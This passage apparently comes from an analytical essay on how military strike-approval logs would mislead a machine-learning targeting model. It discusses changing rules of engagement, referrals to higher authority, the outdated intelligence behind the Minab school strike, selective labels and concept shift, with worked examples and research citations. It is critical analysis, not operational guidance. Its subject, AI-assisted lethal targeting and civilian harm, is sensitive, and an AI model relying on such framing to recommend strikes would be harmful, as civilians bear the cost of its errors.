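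Gersten, deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the campaign against Islamic State, asked for a higher cut-off value when he expected a strike to exceed the existing one. He told Defense Daily that he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a value of 15, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

If that pattern held across the campaign, anyone who read only the outcomes could not tell that the limit existed. To compare the three ways of coding a referral, suppose officers approved 720 of 900 proposals at or below the cut-off and superiors granted all 100 requests above it.

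| Coding of a referral | Approval rate at or below the cut-off | Approval rate above it | Likely lesson for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 80% | 100% | More expected deaths make approval more likely |
| Refusal | 80% | 0% | No strike above the cut-off is acceptable |
| Left out | 80% | No data | None, so the model extrapolates from less harmful strikes |

The first row shows 100 percent because officers refer a strike to a general only when they already want to carry it out, so he sees the cases they find most convincing. A model trained on final outcomes could learn this selection as an official preference for deadlier strikes. Coding referrals as refusals creates the opposite error, because it records a rule about who decides as a ban on the strike.

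The log would need a separate category for referrals, with the name or rank of whoever finally decided. Even then, a granted request might add little evidence about the strike. Gersten took Austin's answer to mean that he should apply his own judgement of proportionality. If he was right, Austin was handing authority back to him, and the two signatures on the file represented only one assessment.

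This is one officer's recollection from years later, and his round figure sounds like emphasis rather than a count. It also concerns urgent requests. He said that when there was time for a discussion, it took hours, but he did not say how those discussions ended. Defense Daily calls him a retired colonel, while CENTCOM's *Inherent Resolve Official Briefs Reporters* (2016) lists him as a major general. A developer who used rank as a proxy for authority would have to resolve such discrepancies.

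### An outdated fact: the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had found American forces responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) cited two sources of its own for the finding that American forces were responsible. President Trump has said that he does not think the United States carried out the strike.

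The school had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. A fence separated the two by 2016, according to the New York Times article that TribLive carried. A satellite image from December 2025, in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), shows people in front of the walled-off building. An analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, a US official told Associated Press, but the people developing targets did not know. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, a Straight Arrow News summary of a CNN report, reports that the analyst's note was in a separate intelligence tool and that the database behind the strike list did not include it.

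The finding of military status was wrong, and that error probably affected the other findings. Staff who believed the building belonged to a naval base had no reason to expect a classroom full of children, so any estimate of civilian harm, and any check of that estimate against a limit, would have been based on the same mistake.

In October 2023, a mid-ranking Israeli officer could approve a strike on a low-ranking Hamas fighter at home. A month later, a new order meant that an officer of that rank could not, even if the officer described the target and the expected deaths correctly both times. The Minab case differs because the description of the target was wrong. No rules of engagement could make a working primary school with no military use a lawful target, so labelling the approval with its policy period would not help.

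Correcting the label alone would make the model worse. If a developer changed "approved" to "refused" but left the rest of the file as it was, the inputs would still describe part of a naval base, and the model would learn to refuse naval bases as targets. The developer has to correct the description first, so that the refusal is paired with a description of a school.

The Minab case involves more than an outdated fact. The Pentagon's databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were old and needed review, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway, for "expediency", according to CNN's sources (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Much of the intelligence on the war's first targets was more than 10 years old because analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts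 before fatal school strike in Iran*, citing the same report). Striking without a fresh review is a decision about how much evidence is enough. If commanders had formally lowered that standard, the Minab approval would combine an outdated fact with a permission that a later commander might withdraw. If they skipped a required check, the approval would be a mistake under the rules in force at the time.

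In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that the use of old data was a legal failure because US forces had not taken all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was part of the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding.

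Hindustan Times also recounts Bloomberg's report that, according to officials, some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, and Bloomberg reported no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault. Neither account suggests that a model trained on approvals chose the school. The danger would come later, if a developer added this decision to such a model's training data as an ordinary approved strike on a base.

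Officials planned to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the US midterm elections in November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Without the report, the public cannot yet tell whether a rule was broken or had been loosened. In an April letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), a group of senators asked Hegseth how the military had identified the target and whether AI had helped to recommend it. They also asked whether staff had estimated collateral damage and foreseen harm to civilians from another strike the same day, in Lamerd. A yes-or-no label does not record the separate findings that these questions concern.

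### Policy, noise, disagreement and bias

A developer might treat the effects of changing rules of engagement as one of the label problems that machine learning researchers have already named, but the standard remedies for those problems would fail.

Label noise is accidental error, such as a clerk entering "approved" for a strike that the officer refused. Annotator disagreement arises when competent people apply the same rule to the same facts and reach different answers, which the law leaves room for. Bias is a consistent leaning that neither the facts nor the rules justify. Some Israeli officers reportedly became less strict about protocol after the Hamas attack, which would count as bias to the extent that they went beyond their orders. A policy-dependent label records a decision that was correct under the rule in force at the time but would be incorrect under a later rule.

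Having several reviewers label each case reduces accidental error. If three reviewers each make an independent mistake 10 percent of the time, their majority is wrong in about 3 percent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). A majority vote does not correct errors caused by an outdated rule. Three officers who correctly apply last year's cut-off value will agree on an answer that is now wrong, and their agreement will make the label look especially reliable.

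A developer could separate these problems by giving old cases to a panel of officers, once with the original rule and once with the current one. If the panel's answers change with the rule, the label depends on policy. If officers disagree under the same rule, the label depends on individual judgement, or on bias if the differences follow a pattern such as the neighbourhood or the officer's unit. If the whole panel rejects the recorded decision under its original rule, the likely causes are a recording error, a mistake by the original officer or a file that omits something that officer knew. An ordinary log doesn't allow these comparisons because usually one officer decides each strike once.

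### Asking for facts or for a judgement

A developer might try to avoid the problem by training on factual labels instead of approvals. People would label facts such as whether a building is a command post or how many people live next door, and software would apply the current rule to them. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan et al., 2023) tested a related idea in non-military experiments. According to MIT News, the study grew out of a project on how models can justify their predictions, during which the researchers noticed that people's answers depended on the kind of label they had to provide.

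The experiments compared factual and normative labels for the same sort of material. For factual labels, people state which features an item has, and the researchers derive violations from those features. For normative labels, people judge whether the item breaks the rule. Under a dress code, for example, a factual question might be whether a garment has a certain feature, and the normative question is whether the outfit violates the code. Models trained on the factual labels found more violations, according to *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?*, a page from Community Jameel, which funds the MIT clinic where one co-author works.

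Balagopalan calls the gap a measurement error, meaning that factual labels do not measure the judgement the model is supposed to reproduce. This error could affect performance more than dataset size does, although developers usually worry more about size. The developer of a targeting model therefore could not assume that accurate facts and a written rule would reproduce officers' decisions.

The error may run in a different direction for strikes than for clothing. People judging a dress code may excuse a trivial breach that a literal reading would catch. If officers were similarly lenient, a model built from facts would refuse more strikes than they did. But officers also use knowledge that the form doesn't record, so a literal rule might approve a strike that an experienced officer would stop because something about the building looked wrong.

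Armed forces would also have to consider how each kind of label goes out of date. An approval can become wrong the day a commander signs a new order, while a correct count of the people in a house at a given hour remains correct under any rules. Factual labels can still become outdated, as the record of the Minab compound did when part of the compound became a school.

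## What a model learns from several policy periods at once

The simplest way to use strike records from several policy periods is pooled training, in which a developer fits one model to all the labels without including each label's period as an input. No public source shows a military doing this, so the argument below rests on reasoning, an invented example, and measurements from other fields, such as chatbot training and policing.

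### An average of the rules

In a simplified example, an officer approves a strike in policy period *t* if the expected number of civilian deaths, *c*, is at most that period's limit, *N*ₜ, and refuses it otherwise. Under a limit of 0, he approves only strikes he expects to kill no civilians. Under a limit of 20, he also approves a strike he expects to kill 15.

Suppose that *c* is the model's only input. Training pushes the score towards the share of approvals among cases with the same inputs. The cases with 15 expected deaths come from several periods, and each period supplies either only approvals or only refusals. The score for harm *c* is therefore

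*s*(*c*) = *w*₁(*c*) × [*c* ≤ *N*₁] + *w*₂(*c*) × [*c* ≤ *N*₂] + …

Each bracket equals 1 if that period's rule allowed the strike and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*ₜ(*c*) is the fraction of all cases with harm *c* that came from period *t*. The model learns the average of the rules, weighted by how many labels each period supplied.

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains, so a policy period with four times as many examples as another counts four times as much. A campaign under loosened rules tends to produce more strikes and hence more labels. In the first nine months of the war in Gaza, for example, Israeli forces fired most of their munitions in the first seven weeks, which included the period of loosest rules, so those weeks would probably supply most of the approvals as well.

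Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the same effect in the human feedback that developers use to train chatbots. They call anything that influenced the labels but is missing from the inputs "hidden context", and one of their examples is a model that ignores the date on which people gave their judgements. They prove that a model trained to predict scores with a squared-error penalty converges to the average over the hidden context. They also tested what happens when a developer merges two labelling instructions. Some raters had picked the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others the more harmless. The researchers then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

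| Training labels | How often the model preferred the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% |

Each instruction supplied half of the pooled labels, and the pooled result is close to 28 percent, the midpoint of the other two. It need not match the midpoint exactly, because these raters compared pairs of replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model trained on such comparisons ranks each option by how often it beats the others, so a mild preference held by most raters can defeat a strong one held by a few. A model trained on officers' choices between two targets would learn this kind of ranking instead of a plain average.

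Old labels can outweigh new ones even when the old ones are completely wrong. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the correct labels abruptly reversed while everything else stayed fixed. A method that relied on its cumulative record of labels kept its old choices, and its accuracy fell from 72.21 percent to 22.54 percent. Giving less weight to the older part of that record brought accuracy back to 67.66 percent. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* that new labels are often scarce compared with historical data, so retraining on new labels after a change of rules runs into the same imbalance.

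### A worked example

Suppose a log holds 10,000 nominations. Officers decided 2,000 under a limit of 0 and 8,000 under a limit of 20, and the mix of expected harm was the same in both periods. A commander then sets a new limit of 5.

| Expected civilian deaths | Share of nominations | Decisions under the limit of 0 | Decisions under the limit of 20 | Learned score | Correct answer under the new limit of 5 |
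|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 800 approvals | 3,200 approvals | 1 | Approve |
| 1 to 5 | 20% | 400 refusals | 1,600 approvals | 0.8 | Approve |
| 6 to 20 | 30% | 600 refusals | 2,400 approvals | 0.8 | Refuse |
| More than 20 | 10% | 200 refusals | 800 refusals | 0 | Refuse |

If the developer uses a decision cut-off of 0.5 and the next 10,000 nominations have the same mix, the model recommends 4,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 = 9,000 of them. The 3,000 with 6 to 20 expected deaths exceed the new limit, so one third of the model's recommendations break the rule now in force.

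Moving the cut-off doesn't solve this, because the two middle bands have the same score. A cut-off below 0.8 lets both through, and one between 0.8 and 1 blocks both, including 2,000 strikes that the new rule allows. The scores are the same because both past rules treated a strike with 3 expected deaths like one with 15, refusing both under the limit of 0 and approving both under the limit of 20.

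A pooled score changes only at limits that were once in force. If the commander had gone back to a limit of 0, a cut-off of 0.9 would have reproduced the rule perfectly. No cut-off can reproduce a limit of 5, because no officer in the log ever applied it.

This result assumes a model flexible enough to match the approval share in every band. A simpler model might force the score to fall steadily as expected deaths rise, so that 3 expected deaths would score higher than 15. The developer could then set the cut-off at the score for 5. But the difference in scores between the bands would come from the shape of the model, not from any officer's decision, and a developer who knows that the limit is 5 could apply it directly.

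Weighting the periods equally doesn't help either, because it gives a fairer average, but the average of 0 and 20 still isn't a rule that anybody ordered. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of models that predict emergencies in intensive care, describes giving each hospital the same influence by weighting every sample by the inverse of its hospital's share of the data. In the example, each label from the small period would count 5 times and each label from the large one 1.25 times. Both middle bands would then score 0.5, exactly on the cut-off, and a rounding error could decide whether the model recommended 5,000 strikes or none.

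Real officers also refuse strikes that the rules permit, because munitions are short or the target isn't worth striking. If they approved only 60 percent of permitted strikes, the scores would be 0.6, 0.48, 0.48 and 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would recommend only strikes with no expected deaths, even though four fifths of the labels came from the period when the limit was 20. A munitions shortage could therefore make the model appear to have learned the stricter rule.

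### What a score of 0.8 means

In the worked example, all the officers would have refused a strike with 10 expected deaths in one period and approved it in the other. An officer who sees a score of 0.8 might wrongly take it to mean that four out of five colleagues would approve the strike.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where people legitimately disagree, developers should train on the full spread of their answers instead of a single winning label. On three image and language datasets, this brought the models' outputs an average of 32 percent closer to the annotators' spread, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. But for strike approvals, the same technique would preserve a split that ended when the commander changed the rule.

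A method from Siththaranjan and colleagues can partly detect such mixtures. The model outputs a range of scores for each option, and the method calculates how much of the variation the known inputs explain. That share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the pooled set. A drop like that suggests that the inputs lack something important, but doesn't identify it. The method also relied on many comparisons between options. A log with one yes-or-no answer per strike holds less information, because 80 approvals in 100 look the same whether two rules or a divided staff produced them.

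### Giving the model the period

A developer who knows the dates can add the policy period as an input. The model can then learn a separate rule for each period, and in the worked example it would reproduce all 10,000 labels. It still can't apply the new limit of 5. If the developer marks new strikes as belonging to the period with the limit of 20, the model recommends the 3,000 that exceed the new limit. If the developer marks them as belonging to the period with the limit of 0, it refuses 2,000 that the new rule allows. The pooled model gave the same two outcomes with a low and a high cut-off.

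A period number identifies which rules were in force but doesn't describe them. Similarly, the 2025 study *Will Annotators Disagree?* notes that a single model of human labellers, given only an annotator's ID, may miss the nuances of that person's judgements. A different design would give the model the limit itself, so that it could learn how decisions depend on that limit.

Adding the period does help the model estimate effects that the rules didn't change. *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) describes a model in which some effects are common to two populations and others differ, with an indicator marking which population each case came from. Poor visibility, for example, might make officers equally cautious in both periods. The model could then estimate that effect from all 10,000 decisions instead of only the 2,000 from the smaller period.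 Since estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, the extra data would cut the error by more than half for the smaller period, but by only about a tenth for the larger one.

The dates also have to be right, because errors in them bring back a weaker version of the pooled average. If a developer wrongly assigned 500 of the 2,000 restrained decisions to the later period, as someone who relied on Mattis's 2017 testimony might have done with Afghan decisions, the two middle bands in that period would score 0.94 instead of 1.

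### Places, units and sensors that stand in for the period

A model can also recover the period without being given it. Suppose that a new sensor supplied the imagery for 10 percent of nominations in the period with the limit of 0 and for 80 percent in the period with the limit of 20, regardless of expected harm. If the developer leaves out the date but includes the sensor, the model can still use the sensor to estimate which period a nomination probably came from.

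| Imagery for a strike with 1 to 20 expected deaths | Refusals, limit of 0 | Approvals, limit of 20 | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the new sensor | 100 | 3,200 | 0.97 |
| From older sensors | 900 | 800 | 0.47 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model recommends a strike with 15 expected deaths if the new sensor took the picture, but does not recommend the identical strike if an older sensor did. The sensor is a good indicator of when the officers made their decisions, though it had nothing to do with what they thought acceptable.

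Several weak clues can have the same effect as one strong one. The odds that a nomination came from the looser period start at 4 to 1, because that period supplied 8,000 of the 10,000 labels. Suppose the nomination's unit, aircraft type and style of target description are independent of one another, and each is twice as common in the looser period. The odds then rise to 32 to 1 and the score again reaches 0.97. A developer can check for this by training a second model to guess the period from the other inputs. In the example, always guessing the looser period is right 80 percent of the time, so accuracy well above that means the inputs reveal the period.

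Removing every such input would be a mistake, because the rule sometimes did depend on the place or the unit. A model needs location to learn the different rules that applied within a city such as Ramadi instead of averaging them, but it would then treat a permission as a lasting feature of the neighbourhood. People living in a block where commanders once accepted 10 deaths would face looser recommendations than people a street away, even after the permission lapsed.

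### Adding referred strikes

So far the simple officer has refused every strike above his limit. In practice, he may refer it to a higher authority. Suppose that all 2,000 strikes above the limits in the worked example went up the chain, and that superiors approved 60 percent of them at every level of harm. The three ways of coding a referral give these scores:

| Coding of a referral | 0 deaths | 1 to 5 | 6 to 20 | More than 20 |
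|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Final outcome | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| Left out | 1 | 1 | 1 | No data |

If the developer records the final outcome, every band passes the cut-off and the model recommends all 10,000 nominations, including 4,000 above the new limit of 5. The higher authority considered each of its 1,200 approvals individually, but the model turns them into a general permission.

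Leaving referrals out removes the limits from the data. The log would then contain 8,000 approvals and no refusals, because the simple officer withheld approval only when a strike exceeded the limit. The same thing happens if nobody records the refusals. The model would have no examples above 20 deaths and nothing in its training to suggest that a strike could be unacceptable.

### A looser limit or more valuable targets

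A developer who does not know the date of an order might try to infer a change of rules from the approvals. Suppose that in one year officers approve 20 percent of proposed strikes with about 10 expected deaths, and in the next year they approve 60 percent. The limit may have loosened, or officers may have accepted that toll only for senior enemy commanders in both years, while the share of these proposals that targeted such commanders rose from 20 to 60 percent.

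The two explanations can produce identical logs. If senior commanders stayed at 20 percent of proposals and new rules let officers accept the same toll for half of the other targets, the approval rate would also be 60 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). More labels wouldn't distinguish the explanations, since the rate would be 60 percent under both. The difference matters once the rules are tightened, because under one explanation a model that approves the strike on a senior commander is still right, and under the other it may be applying a permission that no longer exists.

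Researchers who study police searches have the same difficulty. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) assume that an officer searches a stopped car when the chance of finding contraband exceeds some threshold. They construct two hypothetical situations in which officers search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of those searches. The threshold for red drivers is 30 percent in both situations. The threshold for blue drivers is 35 percent in one, so officers are harder on red drivers, and 25 percent in the other, so they are harder on blue drivers. The two situations can produce the same rates because risk is distributed differently among the drivers in each, and nobody observes that distribution directly.

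Simoiu and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that a driver's risk depends on one component for race and another for the police department, with no interaction between the two. They fitted the model to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest departments in North Carolina. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) explains that this approach lets the analyst infer the overall distribution of risk without observing every factor behind each decision. For strikes, the comparable assumption would be that target value varies by region and limits vary by period, but that the two don't change together. That is hard to believe of a real war, because when limits loosened in Iraq and Syria in late 2015, the coalition also began attacking Islamic State's oil and cash. A log of strike approvals also has no equivalent to the police record of whether each search found anything.

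Overlapping cases would help more. If the log contains proposals from both periods that match in target, expected harm and everything else officers considered, any difference in their approval rates has to come from the rules or from how officers applied them. Without such pairs, the comparison is undefined. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that where one dataset has no cases of a given kind, the change in the correct label for that kind can take any value. An earlier paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), concludes that nobody can rigorously estimate the change in that situation.

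Strict rules can remove the overlap. Staff who know that a commander will refuse any strike with 10 expected deaths may stop proposing such strikes, and the fewer they propose, the less the strict rule affects the model's scores for them. If staff had made 60 proposals with 6 to 20 expected deaths under the limit of 0, instead of 600, the pooled score for that band would rise from 0.8 to 0.98.

Overlap is most likely among decisions made just before and just after an order. In Gaza, proposals from the week before and the week after the Israeli order of 5 November 2023 would be far more comparable than proposals from October and the following spring. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the military also began to conserve ammunition that month. A sudden drop in approvals above a particular number of expected deaths would be further evidence of a written limit. If officers approved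 nearly every strike with 20 expected deaths and almost none with 21, a gradual change in the value of targets could hardly explain the difference.

### Which kind of shift a change of rules is

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the cases it is later used on. Machine learning researchers distinguish three main kinds. In the table, *x* is the description of a proposed strike, *y* is the correct label, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that label given the description.

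| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *p*(*x*), the mix of cases | *p*(*y* \| *x*) | Fighting moves into a city, so more proposals involve apartment blocks |
| Label shift | *p*(*y*), how common each label is | *p*(*x* \| *y*), what the cases with each label look like | A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms don't change |
| Concept shift | *p*(*y* \| *x*), the correct answer for the same case | Often *p*(*x*) | Officers would now refuse a strike that they would have approved last month |

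A change in the rules of engagement is concept shift. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), concept shift can occur when classes are defined relative to some frame of reference. For approvals, that frame is the order in force. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, Lamaakal (2026) calls it "rule-induced concept shift" when somebody deliberately rewrites the definition.

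Lamaakal also points out that a revised threshold affects only the cases between the old and new values. In the worked example, replacing the limit of 20 with 5 changes the correct answer only for strikes with 6 to 20 expected deaths. Under the new limit, 2,800 of the 10,000 old labels are out of date. These are the looser period's 2,400 approvals in that band and the stricter period's 400 refusals of strikes with 1 to 5 expected deaths. The pooled model does slightly worse than its labels, getting 3,000 of the next 10,000 nominations wrong, because the looser period's approvals in the 6 to 20 band outnumber the stricter period's 600 refusals, which are correct under the new rule.

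Label shift is worth checking separately because its standard correction is easy to apply and doesn't require retraining. The correction rescales each score according to how common approvals have become. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) state in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that it assumes the cases within each class look the same as before. A change of limit violates that assumption. In the log, strikes with 6 to 20 expected deaths make up 30 percent of approvals, but under the new limit they should make up none.

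Approvals are 80 percent of the old labels and should be 60 percent of the new ones. Rescaling by those rates lowers the score in both middle bands from 0.8 to 0.6, so the model still gives them the same score and still recommends both at a cut-off of 0.5.

The overall approval rate can also stay the same when the rules change. In a medical example from *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025), the probability of a disease rises from 0.4 to 0.5 among older people and falls from 0.2 to 0.1 among younger people. The two groups are the same size, so the overall rate stays at 0.3. Similarly, if a commander loosened the rules in one province and tightened them in another, the approval rate could stay the same, and a developer who monitored only that rate would not notice either change.

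In an actual campaign, the correct answers and the mix of cases usually change together, as they did within days in Gaza in October 2023.

Whether a new order causes concept shift or covariate shift also depends on what the model receives as input. If the limit in force is part of *x*, the rule "approve if *c* is at most the limit" holds in every period, and a new order changes only one of the inputs, which is covariate shift. The model would still never have seen a limit of 5 in training, and its answer there would depend on how it had learned to interpolate between limits of 0 and 20.

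## Refusals that were never recorded and estimates that were never checked

The worked example assumed that the log contained every strike anyone considered and that every estimate of civilian deaths was right. Real logs probably meet neither assumption. Staff may never propose a target they expect a commander to refuse. Armed forces find out how many civilians a strike killed only if they carry it out and then investigate.

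### What lenders and judges cannot see

Machine learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determined which cases have a recorded outcome. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A court learns whether a defendant would offend before trial only if a judge releases him.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 credit applications, accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults, a rate of 4.2 percent. The rate for all applicants would have been 1.7 percent if all 5,780 rejected applicants had repaid, and 61 percent if none had. The bank turned down the people it thought most likely to default, so 4.2 percent is probably too low, but the records can't show by how much. Lenders sometimes guess the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling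 Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that this improved credit models only modestly, and that correcting how lenders evaluate those models was more promising.

A model trained only on observed outcomes also predicts something different from what its users want to know. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that users want to know whether a defendant will offend, but the model predicts whether he will offend given that a judge thought him safe enough to release.

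Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a constructed population in which a model accepts one person in ten. Training only on the accepted cases pushes the model's single parameter to one end of its permitted range, while training on the complete data would push it to the other end. This happens even though nobody in the example changes their behaviour in response to the model. In practice people often do, as when loan applicants alter their finances to get approved.

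### Targets that nobody proposed

Every proposal in the log has an answer, and De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about human decisions in general. A model that predicts approvals therefore avoids the problem of missing labels, but only for the strikes that staff proposed.

Suppose that in each of two policy periods staff find 1,000 possible targets, each with about 10 expected civilian deaths. Under strict rules they submit only the 20 that involve senior enemy leaders, and their superiors approve 10. Under loose rules they submit all 1,000, and their superiors approve 500. The log includes only submitted targets, so its approval rate is 50 percent in both periods. A model trained on either period would learn a score of 0.5, even though the strict rules prevented 99 percent of the possible strikes and the loose rules prevented half.

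The same thing can happen within a single proposal. An analyst might switch to smaller bombs until the estimate falls below the limit, and the log may keep only the last version. These cases are hypothetical, and it is uncertain how often staff hold targets back in war. They have good reason to, since a proposal that will certainly fail still takes time to prepare.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating refusal as the correct answer in cases that experts nearly always refuse. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff learn what happened to a child only if they investigate. With partly artificial labels, in which staff had correctly dismissed many low-risk calls, a model trained only on investigated cases did poorly on the dismissed ones. This weakness appeared only when the test data included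 those cases. On the real records, the method changed little because staff had confidently dismissed few calls.

Using officers' agreement to fill in missing strike labels would teach the model a temporary rule as if it were permanent, because officers working under the same limit all refuse the same strikes. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, warn that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that the data alone can't rule this out.

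### Outcomes that come mostly from loose periods

A developer might prefer to train a model on the outcomes of past strikes, to predict civilian deaths directly. In the worked example, officers approved 800 strikes under the limit of 0 and 7,200 under the limit of 20. The looser period would therefore supply 90 percent of the outcomes, including every outcome for a strike that staff expected to kill civilians.

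New rules can change how forces strike as well as whether they strike, so the same bomb on the same house can do different harm under different rules. The Israeli order of 7 October 2023 raised the limit on civilian casualties and made warning shots optional, so deaths in the following weeks partly reflect missing warnings. A model trained on those strikes might overestimate how many people a force would kill if it warned them first.

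Missing investigations distort the recorded outcomes further. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes how developers of medical models often label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women less often for heart disease, a model trained on those records will underestimate women's risk. The military equivalent would be to record an uninvestigated strike as having harmed no civilians. Suppose that 30 percent of strikes kill civilians in both cities and villages, but investigators reach half of the city strikes and a tenth of the village strikes. The records would show civilian deaths in 15 percent of city strikes and 3 percent of village strikes, and a model trained on them would predict that village strikes are a fifth as likely to kill civilians as city strikes.

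Chang and Wiens instead treat the labels of untested patients as unknown. Their method estimates each missing label, retrains the model and repeats, while allowing for how likely each patient was to be tested. In simulations and a sepsis task built on clinical records, it reduced the bias between groups while keeping overall accuracy competitive. It still learns nothing about the kinds of patients nobody ever tests.

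### Forecast deaths and actual deaths

Critics of the US military say it has rarely compared its collateral damage estimates with what happened. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who advises the Dutch group PAX, told Defense Daily that the number of anticipated deaths "is never checked against actual deaths". He said ground investigations had stopped in 2015, and that he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile the two numbers in more than 20 years of work on the subject. His own targeting work for Iraq in 2003 relied on historical census figures. He said the estimates could be too high or too low, so some may have stopped strikes unnecessarily.

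The Pentagon replied that its process was rigorous and it routinely updated the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. Mike Howard, its spokesman, said that civilian casualties depend on many things, including the enemy's conduct, so it was "generally not practical" to develop statistics isolating the effect of one tool. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said such statistics were practical, and necessary because predicted and actual harm had differed.

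Howard answered a harder question than the one Garlasco asked. Checking a forecast requires only the forecast and a reliable casualty count, whereas measuring a tool's effect means separating it from everything else that influences casualties. The count is the difficult part when a force has few troops on the ground. Garlasco responded that UN staff had investigated airstrikes in hostile areas, so the Pentagon could too. The exchange took place while Lloyd Austin was defence secretary and does not show what the Pentagon does now.

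Errors in casualty estimates would be hard to detect in a model trained on approvals. Suppose that strikes on 100 similar houses would each kill 8 civilians, but the tool used to estimate casualties forecasts 4 deaths for half of them and 12 for the other half. Under a limit of 5 deaths, officers approve the first 50 strikes and refuse the rest. A model trained on these decisions reproduces them perfectly, and testing it against other approvals would reveal no error, although all 100 strikes would kill the same number of civilians. If engineers later fix the tool so that it forecasts 8 deaths for every house, the model will recommend refusing all 100 strikes, even though no commander has issued a new order.

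Comparing forecasts with deaths would be a great improvement, but the result would depend on the rules of engagement. The tool in this example is right on average, since the mean of 4 and 12 is 8. Under the limit of 5, forces would strike only the houses with forecasts of 4, and the strikes would kill twice as many people as predicted. Under a limit of 20, they would strike all 100 houses, and the average forecast would match the average toll. A developer who doubled every estimate to correct the error found under the limit of 5 would overstate the harm under the limit of 20.

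Investigators could learn a good deal without visiting every site. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) calculated which missing outcomes to recover first to reduce uncertainty about a model's largest errors. The method favors cases whose outcomes are uncertain and would make a large difference to the measured error, relative to the cost of finding out. In a test on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some outcomes and then recovered about 16 percent of them. Choosing them this way removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty, against 16 percent for a random choice. The method requires a stated limit on how much hidden cases may differ from observed ones. If half of the observed loans were repaid and the odds of repayment may differ by a factor of two, then between one third and two thirds of the hidden loans were repaid. An armed force would have little basis for choosing that limit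 until it had investigated some strikes.

### Different decision-makers as a natural experiment

Researchers can infer some missing outcomes without new investigations if people with different standards decided similar cases. For example, a court might randomly assign each defendant to either a strict judge or a lenient one.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
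| Released | 500 | 800 |
| Released and offended | 50 | 140 |
| Lowest possible offending rate if all were released | 5% | 14% |
| Highest possible offending rate if all were released | 55% | 34% |

The rate is lowest if none of the detained defendants would have offended, and highest if all of them would have. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so both ranges describe the same population and the true rate must lie between 14 and 34 percent. From the strict judge's records alone, it could be between 5 and 55 percent.

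The next step also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, which economists call monotonicity. Under this assumption, the lenient judge's 300 additional releases account for the 90 additional offences, so 30 percent of these defendants offended. The strict judge's records contain no outcomes for people like them.

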